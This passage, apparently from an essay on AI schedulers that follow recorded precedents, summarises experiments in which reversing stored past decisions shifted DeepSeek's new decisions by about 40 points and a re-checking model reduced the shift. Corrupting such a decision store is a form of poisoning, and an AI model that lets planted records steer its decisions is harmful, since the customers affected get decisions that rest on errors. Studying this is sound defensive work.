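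Recording a decision does not make the original choice any less free. Two copies of the scheduler in different cities might decide the same case differently by chance and then consistently follow their own precedents, which would give their customers opposite entitlements. Recording does let customers find out what the scheduler will do next time and object beforehand.

Recorded decisions influence current models, but the influence may be limited to cases very similar to the recorded ones. In one run, Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek either near-copies of the request it was deciding or near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Changing the recorded decisions moved approval by 42.7 points with the first kind and by 9.0 points with the second. A court that followed only the closest precedents would behave in roughly the same way. A scheduler like this would follow its earlier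 choice when almost the same parcel came up again, and would be largely free the rest of the time.

Mistaken past decisions influence new ones as much as sound decisions do. Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the decisions in a store of past cases, choosing the cases most likely to come up. This shifted DeepSeek's new decisions by 40.2 points in the direction of the errors. They then had a model decide each past case afresh from its facts before DeepSeek saw it, which reduced the shift to between 5 and 10 points. But the checking model also made mistakes, and on the measure they had planned in advance, which counts those mistakes, checking fell short of the 70% reduction they wanted.

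This check makes sense when a written rule settles the past case and someone has recorded the wrong answer. But it would defeat the purpose of recording a choice that was open when the scheduler made it. If a model decides every old case again before using it, the scheduler follows the model's new answer, and last month's choice no longer binds anyone. The company would do better to mark which records come from open choices and leave those for people to review.
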